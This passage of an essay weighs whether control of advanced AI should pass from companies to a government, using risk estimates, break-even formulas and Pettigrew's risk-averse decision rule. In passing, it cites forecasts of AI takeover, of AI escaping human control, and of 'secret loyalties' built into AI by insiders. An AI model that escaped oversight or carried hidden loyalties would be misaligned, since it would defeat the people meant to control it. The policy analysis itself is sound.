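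In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates risks over the next hundred years but gives no separate figure for dystopia. The researcher Michael Aird explains in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* that Ord includes dystopian scenarios in "other anthropogenic risks", along with nanotechnology, aliens, microbes from other planets and radical scientific experiments. Ord puts the whole group at about 1 in 50, but the risk of dystopia could be higher than that because some dystopian scenarios may belong elsewhere in his table. Ord also gives a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe from "unaligned AI", and Aird can't tell whether this includes AI that faithfully obeys a power-hungry person.

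Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Aird finds even that range surprisingly narrow and thinks the order of magnitude may be uncertain for some risks.

More recent estimates are for events that might lead to lasting tyranny. Tom Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup at 10% over the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence, w/ Tom Davidson*. But a coup in one country might fail within months or leave the rest of the world free.

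The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters. The median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the world's ten largest economies to stay at about two until 2040, but saw a roughly 25% chance that two of the other eight, all now democracies, will become authoritarian if AI progress is rapid. This is a warning about governments that might take control of AI, though a government that is authoritarian in 2040 could still fall in 2050.

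### Estimates for extinction and a good future

Surveys about extinction often combine outcomes that the formula has to separate. In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting on existential risk estimated the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a median of 25% and a range of 5% to 95%. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Most respondents had chosen to work on these dangers, so they were probably more worried than other experts. In an earlier forecasting tournament, estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 ranged from less than one in a million to 37%, even with the most extreme answers excluded.

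One commenter on the survey put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35% and mostly agreed with a colleague who thought a takeover would end in extinction about a quarter of the time. Together these figures imply about a 9% chance of extinction and a 26% chance that AI rules and some people survive. The second outcome is neither extinction nor tyranny by humans, so a careful defender of the argument would list it separately and give it its own value.

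The chance of a good future gets less attention. A database compiled by Aird (2020) includes Ord's estimate of about a one in two chance that humanity will avoid every existential catastrophe and eventually achieve something close to its best possible future. A future could be good without meeting that standard.

The database also shows that most of these numbers have little support. Estimates of the risk from AI range from 0.05% to 50%, though they don't all measure the same thing. Aird warns that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Paul Christiano said of his own estimates, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers."

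A bigger problem is that none of these estimates compares the risk under different controllers. Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025) describes Davidson's 10%, for instance, as covering both secret loyalties that company insiders build into AI and the misuse of automated armies. The formula requires an estimate of how much a handover would change that figure.

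A defender would have to fill the gap with assumptions. Suppose one AI-enabled coup in five led to lasting tyranny, so Davidson's 10% chance of a coup becomes a 2% chance of lasting tyranny. Suppose also that a government project doubled that risk to 4%, an increase of 2 points. The handover would then have to raise the chance of a good future by more than 2 points if L is 100, or by more than 20 points if L is 1,000. Critics could dispute specific assumptions, such as the one in five or the doubling.

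### Ranges instead of single numbers

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of research on threats to humanity's existence, calls quantifying these risks speculative. A single figure such as 10% makes it hard to see how speculative the estimate is. A defender of the argument can be more honest by giving a range for each probability and checking whether the handover is better across all of those ranges.

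Suppose the government's 10% chance of tyranny could be three times too high or too low, as Ord says of his own figures, so that it lies between about 3.3% and 30%. Suppose also that the chance of a good future under the government is between 55% and 70%, while the companies' figures stay the same. In the worst case, government control raises the chance of a good future by 5 points and the chance of tyranny by 30, so the break-even L is about 17. In the best case, it raises them by 20 points and 3.3 points, and the break-even L is 600.

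On all of these figures, someone whose L is below 17 should therefore favour the handover, and someone whose L is above 600 should oppose it. For everyone in between, including those who think tyranny is as bad as a good future is good, the estimates don't settle the question. They could look for evidence that would narrow the ranges, such as how well a proposed board could resist a president, or they could support a smaller or temporary change.

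Ranges are judgements too, and anyone can avoid a conclusion by making them wide enough. Some combinations may also be unrealistic. For example, a government strong enough to raise the chance of a good future by 20 points might also be strong enough to make tyranny much more likely, which would rule out the combination that gives 600.

The formula can be used with less precise estimates than it seems to need, because the break-even L depends only on the ratio between the two rises. If a defender has overestimated both by a factor of two, L stays the same. Judging whether a handover would raise the chance of a good future more than the chance of tyranny can be easier than putting an exact figure on either rise.

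### How risk aversion can reverse the verdict

Even people who agree on every number may reasonably reject expected value as the test. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys each new species as much as the last. She can visit a nature reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve averages 50, but Pettigrew thinks it quite rational to choose the first.

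He uses philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which gives extra weight to worse outcomes. The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement. Ordinary expected value multiplies each improvement by *p*, the probability of doing at least that well. In Buchak's theory, a risk-averse person multiplies by a smaller number, for instance *p*^1.5. An even chance then counts as about 0.35, so the risky reserve is worth about 35 species to Sheila.

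The same rule breaks the tie in the three-outcome example in favor of the companies. With L at 100, both controllers had an expected value of 50. For the companies, the risk-averse value is 0.5^1.5 × 100, or about 35. For the government, it is −100, plus 0.9^1.5 × 100 for the 90% chance of avoiding tyranny, plus 0.6^1.5 × 100 for the 60% chance of a good future, or about 32 in total.

The table gives the break-even L under each rule. The handover is the better choice only if L is lower.

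| Comparison | Expected value | Risk-averse rule |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' original prospects | 100 | 76 |
| Companies' original prospects, half of tyrannies overthrown | 300 | 230 |
| Certain extinction under the companies | 600 | 318 |

If L is 400 and extinction is certain under the companies, expected value favours the handover, but the risk-averse rule favours extinction. Many people will take this as a reason to reject the rule. Pettigrew deliberately uses the rule to reach a similar conclusion in favour of extinction. In his example, donating to a charity that works for a long happy future makes that future slightly more likely, but adds a third as much to the chance of a long miserable one, because efforts to help humanity survive may succeed without making people happy. With probabilities he calls "very speculative", expected value favours this donation, but the risk-averse rule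 favours donating to a charity that works for a painless end to humanity.

Pettigrew knows that many readers will take this as proof that the argument is flawed. In a later version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he remains agnostic about what to conclude. One objection is that a risk-averse person can turn down a sure gain. Suppose Sheila later visits a second pair of reserves, where the risky one has 100 new species in exactly the conditions that leave the first risky reserve empty. If she chooses the safe reserve both times, she sees 98 species, though the two risky reserves together guarantee 100. Pettigrew replies that if Sheila knows about both trips in advance, under the theory she should plan them together and take the 100.

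He also argues that people who decide for others should lean towards caution. In his example, eight climbers share a rope, and the leader has to choose between a dangerous ascent and a safe descent without asking the rest. She knows that five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because a fall would seriously injure people who would not have taken the risk. But he doesn't give the most cautious person a veto. He thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even if some citizens reasonably think them too dangerous.

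A handover would also expose billions of people to risks they had not chosen, but so would leaving the companies in control. The climbers, by contrast, had a safe way down. Leaving the companies in control is the cautious choice in the example only because tyranny is impossible under them. If the two controllers' probabilities were swapped, the same rule would favour the handover.

### Whether the demand for numbers favours the companies

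A supporter of a handover could object that nobody can supply good estimates and that asking for them protects whoever is already in charge. The companies keep building while researchers argue about probabilities, and they hold much of the evidence that would improve the estimates, such as the results of their own safety tests. Doing nothing because the comparison is unsettled would leave the companies in control.

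Caplan comes close to defending such a default. He writes in his 2008 chapter that "moderation and inaction are underrated", because few problems turned out to be as intolerable as they seemed. He points out that countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich gradually, while countries that waged "total war" on it often starved. He also worries that exaggerated fears of disaster could be used to justify a world government that turned totalitarian.

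That is a good reason to distrust emergency powers, but doing nothing about control of AI would not keep things as they are. In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts, 75% expected organisations other than states to gain leverage over the state by 2035, and almost 70% expected AI companies to be the most powerful of those organisations (*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing*, 2026). If they are right, doing nothing would leave AI companies with much more power than they have now.

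But the same demand applies to the companies. Each rise in the formula is the probability under the new controller minus the probability under the baseline, so opponents of a handover need the companies' figures as much as supporters do. Opponents also have to say who could remove a company's leaders and how bad the worst outcomes under its control might be.

There is little reason to assume the companies' figures would be reassuring. In a survey for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a third of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control. Forty per cent saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million people or more. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that respondents also had little confidence in current or proposed safeguards.

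Even if both sides have to give numbers, the side already in control keeps an advantage. A legislature could reduce that advantage by making the companies disclose their test results and by setting a date to decide on whatever estimates exist. It would be fair to ask for stronger evidence before a permanent handover than before a temporary one, because a permanent handover gives up later choices. The same applies to letting a company make its own control permanent, which should also require strong evidence.
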